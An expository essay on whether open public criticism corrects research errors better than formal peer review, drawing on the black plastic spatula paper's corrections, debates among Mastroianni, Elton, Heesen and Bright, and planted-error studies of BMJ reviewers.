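# Whether fast public criticism corrects errors better than slow formal review

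## What does it take to correct an error in research?

Peer review, or formal review, is the assessment of a manuscript by experts whom an editor or a conference chooses, usually before publication and in confidence. Public criticism consists of objections that anyone may publish about a work already in circulation, on blogs, social media, forums or comment pages. The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020) writes in *Peer Review*, an encyclopedia entry, that many scientists see peer review as the crucial hurdle before new research comes out. Its critics say it is slow and misses errors, some call it a failed experiment, and a few would drop it and let readers object publicly. Whether public criticism corrects errors better depends on what correcting an error involves. A paper about kitchen utensils is a useful example because it contained two errors, one much harder to correct than the other.

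### One paper, two errors

In October 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published Liu, Brandsma and Schreder's *From e-waste to living space* (2024), a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods. The researchers, from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, screened 203 products and found high levels of the chemicals in 17, according to Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*. They also estimated that a person cooking with a contaminated utensil would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one retardant, BDE-209. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily intake unlikely to carry any health risk, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. *From e-waste to living space* gave the dose for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms, which put the estimated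 intake at about 80 percent of the limit. The correct dose is 7,000 times 60, or 420,000 nanograms, so the intake was about 8 percent of the limit.

Someone competent has to read the work to find such a slip. A system's *coverage* is the share of works that get a competent critical reading. This paper had many readers, and few papers on plastics get as much attention. CNN reported the findings on October 1, and newspapers and magazines were soon telling people to throw out their spatulas. *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, lists these reports with their dates.

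*Detection*, the share of a work's real errors that its readers notice, was much poorer. The journal missed the multiplication error, and so did reporters, including a skeptical one at Slate, which ran a detailed critique of the research on November 4 and had to add a note about the arithmetic on December 16. On December 6, Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, published the correct product in a column, *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* WHYY's *How does electronic waste end up in black plastic kitchen utensils?* mentions that others noticed too, and a reader's comment under the Columbia post points to a YouTube video maker who had spotted the problem by November 29 and emailed the authors without getting an answer. Outsiders caught what formal review had missed, but even with a very large public readership, the error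 in a one-line calculation took about nine weeks to become widely known.

Others then have to *settle* whether the objection is right. Here a calculator was enough, and the authors conceded the point. The next step is *repair*, a change to the work or its record that tells later readers of the error. The journal issued a correction notice within ten days of Schwarcz's column, and the press was covering it by December 16. The authors apologized but maintained that the mistake did not affect the paper's overall conclusion.

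The last step is *uptake*, which means that people who relied on a wrong claim learn of the correction and stop relying on it. According to *How did the press do on that black spatula story*, many fewer outlets reported the error than had reported the scare. The New York Times published an article on the utensils on December 10 and updated it on December 17, but still didn't mention the factor-of-ten error. The post draws on one blogger's web searches, which can't establish a ratio but do show fairly clearly that the error got less coverage.

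The second error was harder to see. The authors had misapplied an exposure formula taken from earlier experiments in which other researchers immersed pieces of black plastic in hot oil. In December 2024 Scientific American still described the 34,700 figure as correct. Mark Jones, an industrial chemist and consultant, disputed it in a trade magazine in January 2025 and then asked *Chemosphere* for a retraction, a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The journal issued a second correction instead, which Retraction Watch's *Viral paper on black plastic kitchen utensils earns second correction* (2025) reported in July, seven months after Schwarcz's column. In *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) admit the misinterpretation and recalculate the exposure. Using the median concentration in four contaminated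 utensils (250,000 nanograms per gram), a transfer rate into oil of 11.7 percent and a constant of 0.27, they get about 7,900 nanograms a day, roughly 2 percent of the reference dose.

Jones does not accept the new number either. In *A Failed Quest*, his account of the affair, he points out that the laboratory had analyzed nine utensils and that the authors dropped five: two peelers, which never go into hot oil, and three utensils with levels too low to measure. Counting those five as zeros lowers the average to 3,480 nanograms and makes the median zero. The authors reply that they wanted a worst case, the exposure of someone who owns a contaminated utensil. The two sides are partly answering different questions, and each calculation is reasonable for its own question. Jones's other objection is more damaging. The corrigendum discloses that the four samples came from the utensils' grips,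 and he argues that a grip does not sit in the oil, so the formula does not apply. The authors concede that nobody knows how much the grips touch hot oil in use.

They also disagree about where the original 34,700 came from. The authors say it came from the median for kitchen utensils, while Jones says it came from the mean of all twenty items in the detailed analysis, including toys and hair accessories. He gives that mean as 1,095 milligrams per kilogram, which the corrigendum's formula converts to about 34,600 nanograms, and this supports his reading.

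The journal's editors did not retract the paper, which now has two corrections. The authors say that they set out to learn whether the chemicals were present, and that this finding still holds. Jones replies that the exposure estimate was in the abstract and made the headlines. A faster or more open process would not have ended this argument, because the two sides disagree about what the paper's conclusion was. National Geographic's *Here's why everybody is currently avoiding black plastic kitchen utensils* gives 8 percent as the true figure, which the second correction made obsolete.

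"Faster" and "better" are therefore separate claims. The multiplication error was corrected within days once Schwarcz had spoken up, but many readers of the original headlines probably never heard about it. The exposure formula took months of letters and was only partly corrected, in a way its main critic rejects. The quick, open channels that spread the correction had also spread the original scare, and to more people. The case is not a fair test of formal review at its best, because *Chemosphere* had other problems. According to a Retraction Watch report quoted by a reader under the Columbia post, the indexing service Web of Science removed the journal that same December for failing its editorial quality criteria.

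### How the two systems run

Formal review begins with an editor, who reads a submission and either rejects it or sends it to referees. Most rejections happen at this first step. If the paper goes to referees, they report, the authors revise and reply, usually for at least one round, and the editor decides. Dan Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, says the whole process takes three months to a year. A paper that one journal rejects starts again at the next, and Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, note that the full cycle of rejection and revision may take years. At almost all journals, the referees know who the authors are but remain anonymous to them.

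Referees have power because they raise their objections before the editor has agreed to publish, so the authors have to answer. Critics lack that power after publication. A critic writes to the editor, the editor forwards the letter to the authors, and much then depends on what they will concede. When Jones sent such a letter, the authors offered a correction, the editor let him revise his letter to take account of it, and the journal printed the letter with a rebuttal from the authors. By Jones's account, the editor did not let him answer the rebuttal in the journal and suggested that he continue on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on academic articles.

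Public criticism has no editor to manage it. On a forum, a website where members post, comment and vote, an author publishes a piece and the first objections may arrive within hours. The author replies, other members join in, and votes move some comments up the page. If an objection convinces the author, they can edit the post the same day. But nobody is responsible for finding a qualified reader or deciding when the matter is closed. A post gets no competent review if it doesn't interest anyone qualified, and its author can ignore objections. Elton thinks it naive to expect scientists to improve their manuscripts after publication, because their careers reward the next paper. The *Chemosphere* authors did correct their paper twice, first amid worldwide press attention and then at the insistence of a retired man with time to spare, but most papers attract neither.

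In practice, public criticism and formal review overlap. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, formal review, so readers can criticize it right away, even while referees are still reviewing it. In fields where preprints are common, most research gets public comment as a preprint, formal review at a journal or conference, and public comment again after publication, so an error that survives has often got past both systems.

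AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Its results appear in conference papers on machine learning, in preprints, on AI companies' websites, and in posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some of these results never go through formal review.

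### How refereeing became the standard

Refereeing became mainstream only between about 1950 and 1970. According to the publisher's summary of Baldwin's *In Referees We Trust?*, journals attached to scientific societies set up the first refereeing systems in the early nineteenth century, but many institutions deliberately did without them and seemed no less reliable. *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of “Peer Review”* (Baldwin, 2018) found that outside reports remained optional for editors well into the twentieth century. The United States founded its National Science Foundation in 1950, and by Elton's figures government funding for science rose twenty-five-fold between 1948 and 1953. Papers multiplied, and editors who could no longer judge them all turned to outside experts. Some famous journals held out longer, and *Nature* did not require refereeing until 1973,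 nor *The Lancet* until 1976.

Refereeing gained its authority partly through an argument about public money. In its early years the foundation's leadership often decided grants itself and gave no reasons for refusals, and members of Congress complained of a system "protected by a cloak of secrecy." Some wanted Congress to control the grants directly, and Congress held hearings on the matter in 1975. Scientists needed to look accountable without losing their say over funding. In Baldwin's account, they and their supporters argued that expert refereeing made science as a whole credible, and that taking funding decisions away from experts would corrupt science itself. The belief that only peer-reviewed work is legitimate spread from there. This history isn't evidence that refereeing fails to catch mistakes. But the experiments Elton could find in which researchers planted errors in manuscripts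 to see what referees caught date from 1998 to 2008, more than twenty years after the hearings.

### Longino's four conditions

In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), the philosopher Helen Longino set out four conditions a community must meet for criticism to improve its beliefs. It must have public venues for criticism. Its beliefs must change over time in response to criticism; tolerating dissent is not enough. Longino calls this "uptake," in a broader sense than the spread of a correction to people who relied on the claim. Critics and authors must have shared standards to appeal to. Finally, the community must have what she calls tempered equality of intellectual authority, meaning that everyone's arguments get a hearing, and differences in expertise may affect how much weight they carry, but rank, money and connections may not.

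The conditions for correcting errors favor neither system in advance. Confidential referee reports do badly at giving criticism a public venue, since the best objection to a paper may be in a file that only the editor, the referees and the authors have read. Some journals have changed this; *Meta-Psychology*, as Aczel and colleagues describe, publishes its reviews and decision letters as they are written. A public forum provides a venue almost by definition. Formal review is better at getting authors to respond, at least before publication, because an author who ignores a referee may have the paper rejected, while ignoring a commenter may have no consequences.

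Shared standards are hard to secure, even when they are written down. The publisher's guidelines in the *Chemosphere* case allow retraction where there is clear evidence that a major error, such as a miscalculation, has made the findings unreliable. Jones and the editors applied the same guideline and came to opposite conclusions. Members of a forum may agree on standards that specialists elsewhere would reject, which makes disputes easier to settle without making the result any more correct.

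Equality of authority can fail in both formal review and public forums. A referee who can see a famous name on a manuscript may go easier on it, and forum members may not raise objections to a well-known member's post that they would raise to a newcomer's. Jones had no funding and no university post, but he did get a letter into the journal. The paper and both corrections are free to read, but Jones says his letter is behind a paywall.

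## Why do some say peer review is a failed experiment?

Adam Mastroianni, a psychologist then at Columbia Business School, made this argument in *The rise and fall of peer review* (2022), on his blog Experimental History. He treats the spread of refereeing after the Second World War as an experiment that scientists ran on themselves without a control group, and he thinks the results show that it failed.

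He argues, roughly, that an intervention that takes a lot of work should bring large benefits, and that nobody can see any from peer review. He says referees miss planted errors and fraud, and scientists don't behave as though review mattered. He thinks a weak check is worse than none because it gives false assurance. He also argues that science advances through its best work, so keeping bad papers out matters less than letting good ones through. Some of these premises are much stronger than others.

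### Costs and benefits

Mastroianni argues that peer review takes a lot of time and money without visibly improving science. He cites an estimate that scientists spend a combined 15,000 years reviewing papers every year, while papers wait months or years and universities pay millions for access to the journals. He says the benefits should be obvious by now, just as a $100 million gift to a school system should produce obvious gains for students within a few years, but he finds no such gain in science. Research productivity has been flat or falling for decades in many fields, many published findings don't replicate, and scientists rate the Nobel-winning discoveries made before refereeing became standard at least as highly as later ones.

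The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replied within days in *A scientist says that peer review is obsolete* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022). He says that social or economic factors may explain the productivity figures, and that new ideas may displace old ones less often because science is getting closer to the truth. A reader adds in the comments that Nobel discoveries are the wrong test of peer review, since it is meant to deal with the weakest research.

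Mastroianni had already conceded much of this. He calls the trends "all confounded" and says they leave us with no idea whether peer review helped. In *The dance of the naked emperors*, a follow-up on the same blog, he answers critics by arguing that the burden of proof is on defenders of a system supposedly based on evidence, who should be able to count its benefits and show that they outweigh its drawbacks. That is a fair demand, but finding that nobody has shown a benefit is much weaker than finding that peer review failed.

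There is also some direct evidence that review helps. Elton cites a 1994 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* which found that review improved papers on 34 of 35 measures of quality, most of all in how authors discussed the limitations and implications of their results. In a 2008 survey of 3,040 scientists, 90 percent said that review had improved their work. Mastroianni is unimpressed by such testimony because 15,000 years of labor ought to produce some helpful comments. The improvements in the 1994 study are a visible, if modest, benefit, but the study mainly measured communication, statistics and reporting, so we can't tell from it whether refereed papers are more often true.

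### Missed errors and fraud

In the four studies that Elton lists, referees caught only 15 to 34 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Mastroianni argues that if review worked, we would hear of professors losing their jobs after submitting fake papers. Instead, he says, nearly every news story about fraud involves a paper that was already published when someone discovered the problem, often someone in the author's own laboratory. He says this is partly because referees almost never look at the data.

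Elton points out that the errors referees catch are less visible than the ones they miss. Fraud they catch is also hard to see, because referee reports are confidential and an editor who suspects fraud can reject the paper without saying why. A lack of news stories about referees catching fraud therefore proves little. Even so, Mastroianni is probably right about fraud. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), by the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright, cites work in which referees admit that they avoid alleging fraud even when they suspect it, and a criminologist's finding that referees had detected virtually none.

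However, one of Mastroianni's examples supports formal review. He reports that an editor started asking authors for their raw data after they submitted papers, and half of them refused and withdrew. The editor suspected that some of the data had never existed. The editor caught this likely fraud before publication by using a power that outside commenters don't have.

Mastroianni doubts that anyone could get nearly 30,000 journals to adopt a good reform, and thinks stricter review would make papers duller and their authors more timid. Elton agrees that training and paying referees has achieved little. He would prefer that journals employ more specialists in statistics, and cites a randomized trial in which such specialists improved reporting more than ordinary referees with guidelines did.

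### What scientists do

Mastroianni argues that scientists don't act as if they take peer review seriously, even though they say they do. After a rejection, they usually send the same paper to another journal. Most journals never publish the reviews, and few people ask to see them. Scientists also read preprints and use polling data from Pew and Gallup without waiting for peer review.

This evidence also fits a less damaging explanation, that specialists can judge preprints in their own field by reading the methods. Journalists, officials and scientists from other fields often can't, so specialists' habits are weak evidence about whether review helps anyone else. Mastroianni himself says that hiring committees and grant agencies do act as though only refereed work counts. In a later essay on Experimental History, he responds that when scientists tell him bad research must be kept out of journals,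 their concern is really about status, and he thinks they often mean that people shouldn't gain standing they don't deserve.

### Is a weak check worse than none?

Mastroianni thinks peer review leads readers to trust papers that it hasn't checked well. He likens it to a government beef inspection in which a man sniffs the meat and puts an official sticker on whatever smells all right. The inspector would catch some bad meat and miss most of it, but shoppers would trust the sticker. Mastroianni's example is the paper linking vaccines to autism, which a prestigious journal published after review and did not retract for twelve years.

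Whether peer review does net harm depends on how many bad papers it stops and how much less careful it makes readers. Neither Mastroianni nor his critics offer figures for either. The twelve-year delay in retracting the paper was also mainly a failure to correct an error after publication. If the paper had been posted on a personal website instead, no editor could have retracted it. And if readers trust peer-reviewed papers too much, journals could add a warning. Mastroianni himself proposes one for every paper, saying that nobody has really checked whether it is true, which would address false assurance without abolishing peer review.

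Heesen and Bright take the needs of outsiders more seriously, and list them among the difficulties for their own view. When a paper has been refereed, at least one fairly disinterested expert has judged that it deserves an audience. But Heesen and Bright share the worry about overconfidence, and note that people trying to mislead the public have exploited the prestige of refereed claims.

### Strong links and weak links

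Most of Mastroianni's case rests on a claim about whether science is a weak-link problem, where the outcome depends on the worst contributions, or a strong-link problem, where it depends on the best. His example of a weak-link problem is food safety. One contaminated product can kill, so it makes sense to enforce minimum standards. Music is a strong-link problem, because people play what they like and ignore the rest. Inspectors who stopped anyone from playing out of tune would do more harm than good, because they would also suppress good music.

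He groups science with music. Theories that explained the world better replaced phlogiston and the Earth-centered universe, and no authority had to suppress the old ideas. If he is right, removing bad papers helps science little, and a filter that also removes strange but brilliant papers does great harm.

The forum post *A model of strong link science and peer review* presents a simple model of how the quality of research relates to its eventual impact. In strong-link science, impact is nearly the same for poor and average work and then climbs steeply with quality, so a few percent of projects account for most of the progress. The author argues that even if referees could perfectly remove the worse half, the average impact of the remainder would barely rise, and the resources spent on reviewing could easily cancel the gain.

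Filtering out weak papers can help readers even if science is a strong-link problem, in which progress depends on the best work. Suppose one paper in 100 is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing. Removing 50 of the worthless papers raises the average value from 1 to 2 and doubles a reader's chance of picking the valuable one at random. If the papers were instead worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, removing the worst 50 would raise the average from 50.5 to 75.5, or by about half. A perfect filter therefore helps a searching reader proportionally more when science is a strong-link problem. But mistakes also do more harm, since a filter that rejects the one valuable paper loses everything. So the argument against peer review depends on how often referees reject the best work.

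Journals certainly reject groundbreaking work sometimes. Elton mentions that *Science* and *Nature* both turned down Kary Mullis's paper on the polymerase chain reaction, which later won him a Nobel Prize. He adds that such work almost always gets published somewhere, though often a year or more late. Mastroianni worries more about work that never gets written. He argues that people who need referees to like their ideas learn not to have unpopular ones. Nobody can count those missing papers or the errors that referees kept out of print.

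Bad work also does harm before it is discredited. Elton cites fraud in Alzheimer's research that misdirected hundreds of millions of dollars, the 3,200 papers on cold fusion, and the laboratories that dropped other projects to work on the supposed superconductor LK-99. Mastroianni, whose claim is about the long run, grants that bad ideas can use up resources and that sorting good from bad can take longer than a human lifetime.

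Many people can't wait that long. One reader who commented on the strong-link essay uses research papers at work and has a doctor friend who complains that the evidence behind some common drugs is weak. The reader says the average quality of research matters a great deal for such uses. Mastroianni's own example supports this. You want to avoid a bad doctor for a routine procedure, but you need the best one for a terminal disease. Science probably contains both kinds of problem, and his view probably fits the search for new theories better than it fits findings that people act on soon after publication.

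### A paper without referees

About a month before publishing his essay, Mastroianni posted a psychology paper, "Things Could Be Better," online without sending it to a journal. He wrote it in ordinary language, with jokes, and posted all the data and code. He reports that thousands of people found it, strangers emailed him thoughtful reviews, and it got more views than his last paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He also says he received more useful criticism on it than on anything else he had published.

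Elton looked through the more than 100 comments on the blog and judged that only 5 to 10 percent offered criticism or potentially useful scientific feedback. Most of the others agreed or gave praise. Still, 5 or 10 useful comments is a decent number next to two or three referee reports, even if a report usually goes deeper than a comment. Other papers might not get as many. This one dealt with an easily understood side of human psychology, and Elton doubts that a paper on a new immunotherapy or quantum material would attract the same interest.

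Elton had also attributed the attention to Mastroianni's existing subscribers, but Mastroianni corrected him. He had posted the paper on PsyArXiv, a preprint site for psychology, the night before it went on his blog, forgetting that an automated Twitter account announces new papers there. By morning thousands of people had read and downloaded it. He didn't need a following to reach them, but the account announces every paper, so the announcement alone can't explain why this one took off. Mastroianni also told Elton that the point is to reach people who could build on the findings, not to go viral, and that authors need to do this by getting to know others in their area. That is harder for a newcomer with no contacts.

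Coyne asks how readers would find anything in a flood of unvetted papers. Mastroianni compares this fear to worrying that people would print Nobel Prizes at home if the committee let them. Nobody would bother, because the prizes would be worthless, and researchers would likewise have no reason to churn out papers if publishing earned no credit. This may be right about papers written only for credit, but it doesn't help readers decide which unknown authors to read.

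Elton argues that formal review helps new researchers by forcing at least two experts to read their work, which he thinks matters more than people realize. When a journal also hides authors' names, newcomers can compete on equal terms with well-known researchers. Both advantages are real but limited, because most rejections come before any referee has seen the paper and few journals hide authors' names. At one biomedical journal that did, a 1985 study found that 34 percent of referees could still identify an author or the department.

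Mastroianni doesn't want everyone to follow his example. After seeing Elton's article before publication, he wrote that he had never proposed replacing universal review with universal PDF uploads. "What I really object to is universal systems," he told Elton, and he hopes people will try many ways of publishing. In his earlier follow-up, he also told people who find review helpful to keep using it. This position is easier to defend than the original essay because it assumes less. Nobody should keep using review if it is worse than nothing, but trying other arrangements alongside it makes sense even if its value is merely unproven.

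### The philosophers' version

Heesen and Bright go further than Mastroianni's clarified position, and argue more carefully than he does in his essay. They would abolish review before publication. Authors would post a paper to an online archive when they judged it ready, then publish new versions as comments came in. Journals would become curated collections of papers already in circulation, chosen through review after publication. Their argument doesn't cover the review of grants or conference abstracts.

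In a shorter essay for a general audience, Bright and Heesen compare the result to Reddit and the film site Rotten Tomatoes. Scientists would comment and vote on papers, and readers could sort papers by everyone's scores or by those of certified experts, such as people with a relevant PhD.

Their test is whether a change would help science produce more knowledge in less time, leaving aside fairness for its own sake. They go through the likely effects one at a time:

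| Heesen and Bright's verdict | Effects of abolishing review before publication |
|---|---|
| Improvement | Faster sharing of results; more freedom for researchers to choose how they spend their time; less harm from real or expected gender bias; savings for libraries; careers that depend more on citations and less on journal names; less power for editors |
| No clear difference | Sorting good papers from bad; detecting fraud; following fashions; lasting credit for important work |
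| Too little evidence | Assurance for outsiders; the advantage of people who are already famous |

Making papers public while experts review them has benefits that are hard to dispute. Other researchers see the work sooner, and a large preprint archive costs only about $10 per article to run, by one estimate. The claim that referees can't sort papers by merit is more debatable. Heesen and Bright reason that if referees could discern merit, they should agree about the same paper, and studies find little agreement. But two referees who disagree may each have noticed a different real fault.

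Heesen and Bright's overall argument counts the effects that favor keeping review against those that favor abolishing it, leaving out any where the evidence favors neither. On their reading, some effects favor abolition and none favor keeping review, so nobody has to decide how much each one matters. But this method treats an effect nobody has measured the same as one that makes no difference. If public trust in science fell sharply without refereed journals, that loss alone could outweigh all the gains. Heesen and Bright acknowledge "considerable inductive uncertainty" about their conclusion and ask for research on these points.

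The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom replied in the same journal, in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022). He argues that they left out the harm to knowledge from making the switch, some ways review before publication helps avoid bias, and the drawbacks of many more papers. The harm from switching might be worth accepting once for a lasting gain. The number of papers is a more serious problem, because the proposal relies on researchers to find the right ones and choose to read them.

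### Smith and Greenhalgh

Richard Smith, who edited the *British Medical Journal* from 1991 to 2004, became a critic of peer review. In *Classical peer review* (2010), he quoted Drummond Rennie, another medical editor: "If peer review was a drug it would never be allowed onto the market." In *The peer review drugs don't work* (2015), he described an experiment in which his journal put eight errors into a short paper and sent it to 300 reviewers. The median reviewer found two, and a fifth found none. Smith concluded that, with the web, everything can be published and the world can decide what is important.

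Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the 300 reviewers. In a letter published the following week, she recalled telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable and listing three fatal flaws. She offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report, but they never asked. She was sure that many others had done the same. If she is right, the experiment measured how many errors reviewers chose to write down, not how many they noticed or whether they would have stopped the paper.

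Smith called the reviewer's objection a small technical point about one study. She had no evidence that others had behaved as she did, he wrote, and his journal had run similar studies more than once. He is right that one reviewer's recollection can't overturn the result. But repeating the experiment doesn't help if every version counts listed errors, because a referee who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to list the rest. Smith claimed more broadly that there is substantial evidence of the downside of peer review "and virtually none of the upside."

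### Unproven is not the same as worse

There is near consensus that the value of review before publication is unproven, and that conclusion seems reasonable. Smith cites a 2007 Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the medical evidence, that found little empirical support for peer review as a way to ensure the quality of biomedical research. Aczel and colleagues agree that a fair assessment would need more comprehensive and rigorous data. Elton, who defends the system, says we don't know whether its benefits justify its costs.

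These arguments don't show that open criticism would do better, because none of them compares it with peer review. A reader commenting on Smith's article asked how anyone can judge peer review without such a comparison. Mastroianni's evidence is one successful paper of his own. Heesen and Bright point to parts of mathematics, physics and geoscience that already work roughly as they propose, but they know of no detailed comparative studies and say they can't guarantee their system would work as advertised. Public criticism would therefore also fail Rennie's standard.

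A referee who catches a quarter of a paper's errors may be doing badly, but may still be doing better than online readers would. To find out, someone would have to give comparable papers to referees and online readers, then count the errors that each group found and the authors fixed. Elton and Mastroianni disagree about most of this, but both want more experiments.

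## How many errors do reviewers catch before publication?

Researchers measure how well referees catch errors by planting mistakes in a paper, usually one that a journal has already accepted or published, then sending it out for review and counting how many of the mistakes the reports identify. Mastroianni, on Experimental History, cites three such studies with detection rates of 25, 29 and 30 percent. Elton cites four, with rates of 15, 25, 29 and 34 percent. Both draw on much the same few experiments, most of them at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ). Elton's lowest figure probably comes from a division error.

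### The experiments at the BMJ

Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn described one trial in the *1997 Abstracts* of the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into reviewing. With the authors' permission, Godlee and her colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 reported. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. This seems to be the experiment that Smith described and Greenhalgh remembered, though Smith put the number of reviewers at 300.

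The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses they found. A fifth group received the paper as an ordinary submission and didn't know about the study. Its results were also no different, which is some reassurance that reviewers don't behave very differently when they know they're being tested.

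Two other trials at the same congress found that hiding authors' names did not improve editors' ratings of the reviews. Seeing the names may affect what reviewers recommend more than how many errors they find. Aczel and colleagues cite a computing conference where reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, reported a larger trial, with 609 BMJ reviewers. They removed the authors' names from three published papers, each describing a randomized trial of different ways to organize clinical work, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full day of training, another received a self-study package, and a control group got neither. The second paper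 went out two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

| Group | Major errors found, second paper (of 9) | Major errors found, third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Self-study package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Training day | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |

Training helped reviewers find about one more major error out of nine. By the third paper the gap had narrowed, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. On a five-point scale, editors rated the self-study group's reviews of the second paper 0.29 points higher than the control group's, less than the 0.4-point difference that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor.

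*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of brief interventions (training, mentoring and feedback) with 616 reviewers at the BMJ and the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. It found no effect on the quality of reports, though results varied a lot between trials and the margin of error was wide. Another study at the Peer Review Congress found that reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote somewhat better reviews, by a quarter of a standard deviation. That is only a correlation, but it fits Elton's preference for hiring statistical specialists over running courses for everyone.

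In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reexamined the training trial to see which errors the reviewers had caught. Across all groups, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29 percent), 2.71 in the second (30 percent) and 3.0 in the third (33 percent). ASAPbio, which promotes new approaches to publishing in the life sciences, lists the 2004 and 2008 papers under a single trial.

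Elton's "four independent studies" are really three. His 25 percent matches Godlee's finding that reviewers caught two of eight weaknesses, and his 29 percent matches the result for the first paper in the training trial. His 15 percent probably comes from dividing the 2.13 major errors that untrained reviewers found in the trial's second paper by all 14 planted errors, although only nine were major. Dividing by nine gives 24 percent. The remaining figure, 34 percent, must then come from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the only other journal in his set. With 24 percent in place of 15, the two critics' figures hardly differ, and a single reviewer reports about a quarter to a third of the major errors.

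### Did reviewers miss the errors or just not list them?

Greenhalgh's objection to the first BMJ experiment may also apply to the training trial. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. But the 2008 analysis suggests that early stopping doesn't fully explain the low error counts. Reviewers who stopped for this reason would have recommended rejection, so if early stopping explained most of the low counts, the other reviewers should have listed more errors. Schroter and colleagues found that they listed fewer. Over 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed out a paper's biased randomization, the error that reviewers caught most often, while fewer than 40 percent of the others did. Those others who didn't mention it probably missed it, though early stopping may still have lowered the counts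 of reviewers who recommended rejection.

In her letter answering Smith, Greenhalgh also argued that artificial studies remove reviewing from its social context. The training trial was artificial in that reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and the journal did not pay them. Some searched the literature and found the original articles, then either assumed the papers were good or realized that someone had corrupted them and looked harder.

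Reviewers do no better with real manuscripts, however. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. Reporting deficiencies are usually omissions, and reviewers may not mention those they think are minor, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

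Counting errors understates how useful the reviewers were to an editor. Schroter and colleagues considered the test papers poor enough that reviewers should have recommended rejecting them. Among reviewers who went on to later papers, 70 percent recommended rejecting the first one, as did 58 percent of those who dropped out. An editor with two or three such reports would probably have rejected the paper, even if the reports missed half of its errors.

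But the papers in the trial were unusually bad, with nine major errors each. If a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one of the nine is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 percent, compared with 30 percent for a paper with a single major error. An editor who screens submissions will already have removed many of the worst papers, so the trial's rejection rates probably overstate how often referees stop a plausible paper with one serious mistake.

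We also can't tell from the trials how often reviewers object to things that are correct. Every paper reviewers were given contained planted errors, so a reviewer who recommended rejecting everything would have had a perfect record. Trained reviewers in the 2004 study recommended rejection more often than untrained ones. They also found more of the planted errors, so better judgment probably explains some of the difference, but they may also have been harsher.

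### Adding more readers

Journals usually send a paper to more than one referee. If each of three referees independently finds 30 percent of the errors, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.7³, or about 34 percent, so together they would find about 66 percent.

Three referees who each find 30 percent of errors would together find about 66 percent if they worked independently and every error were equally easy to spot. That estimate is optimistic, because some errors are harder to see than others and referees tend to miss the same ones. If a third of the errors are easy, with a 60 percent chance that a given referee spots each one, and the rest are hard, with a 15 percent chance, a single referee finds 30 percent on average. Three referees find 94 percent of the easy errors but only 39 percent of the hard ones, or 57 percent overall. If every referee found the same 30 percent,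 the second and third would add nothing. Errors in the BMJ papers did vary in difficulty. Reviewers caught the biased randomization much more often than the average error, and Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors to do with a study's context.

Reviewers also vary in how many errors they catch. *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay partly about failures of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58 errors. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had spotted each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers were evidently much better than others, so what happens to a paper depends a good deal on whom the editor asks.

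Ten public commenters who each independently find 10 percent of a paper's errors would together find 65 percent, about as many as three independent referees who each find 30 percent. Open comment could therefore match formal review even if each commenter were less careful than a referee, as long as there were enough commenters and they didn't all notice the same errors.

The 10 percent is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have run a planted-error experiment on open commenters. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a pilot trial in teaching young doctors to review, which used five neurology manuscripts, including a literature review and an observational study, with ten planted errors in each. The method could be adapted for open commenters, but posting deliberately false medical papers in public would be irresponsible, and warning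 readers about the errors would change how they read. Researchers could more easily count the errors that commenters find in real preprints, but they wouldn't know how many there were to find.

It isn't clear how far these rates apply outside medicine. The experiments are old, and Elton points out that they come from two medical journals, where many of the reviewers may be overworked doctors. The BMJ training trial used only reports of randomized trials. A referee checking a proof or rerunning a program has a different job, and might do it much better or much worse.

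### What changes between submission and publication

Other researchers compare manuscripts before and after review. The best-known example is the 1994 *Annals of Internal Medicine* study that Elton cites in defense of review. He reports that one of the largest gains it found was in the use of confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. He also cites studies that compared preprints with their published versions and found clearer abstracts and better reporting of methods after review.

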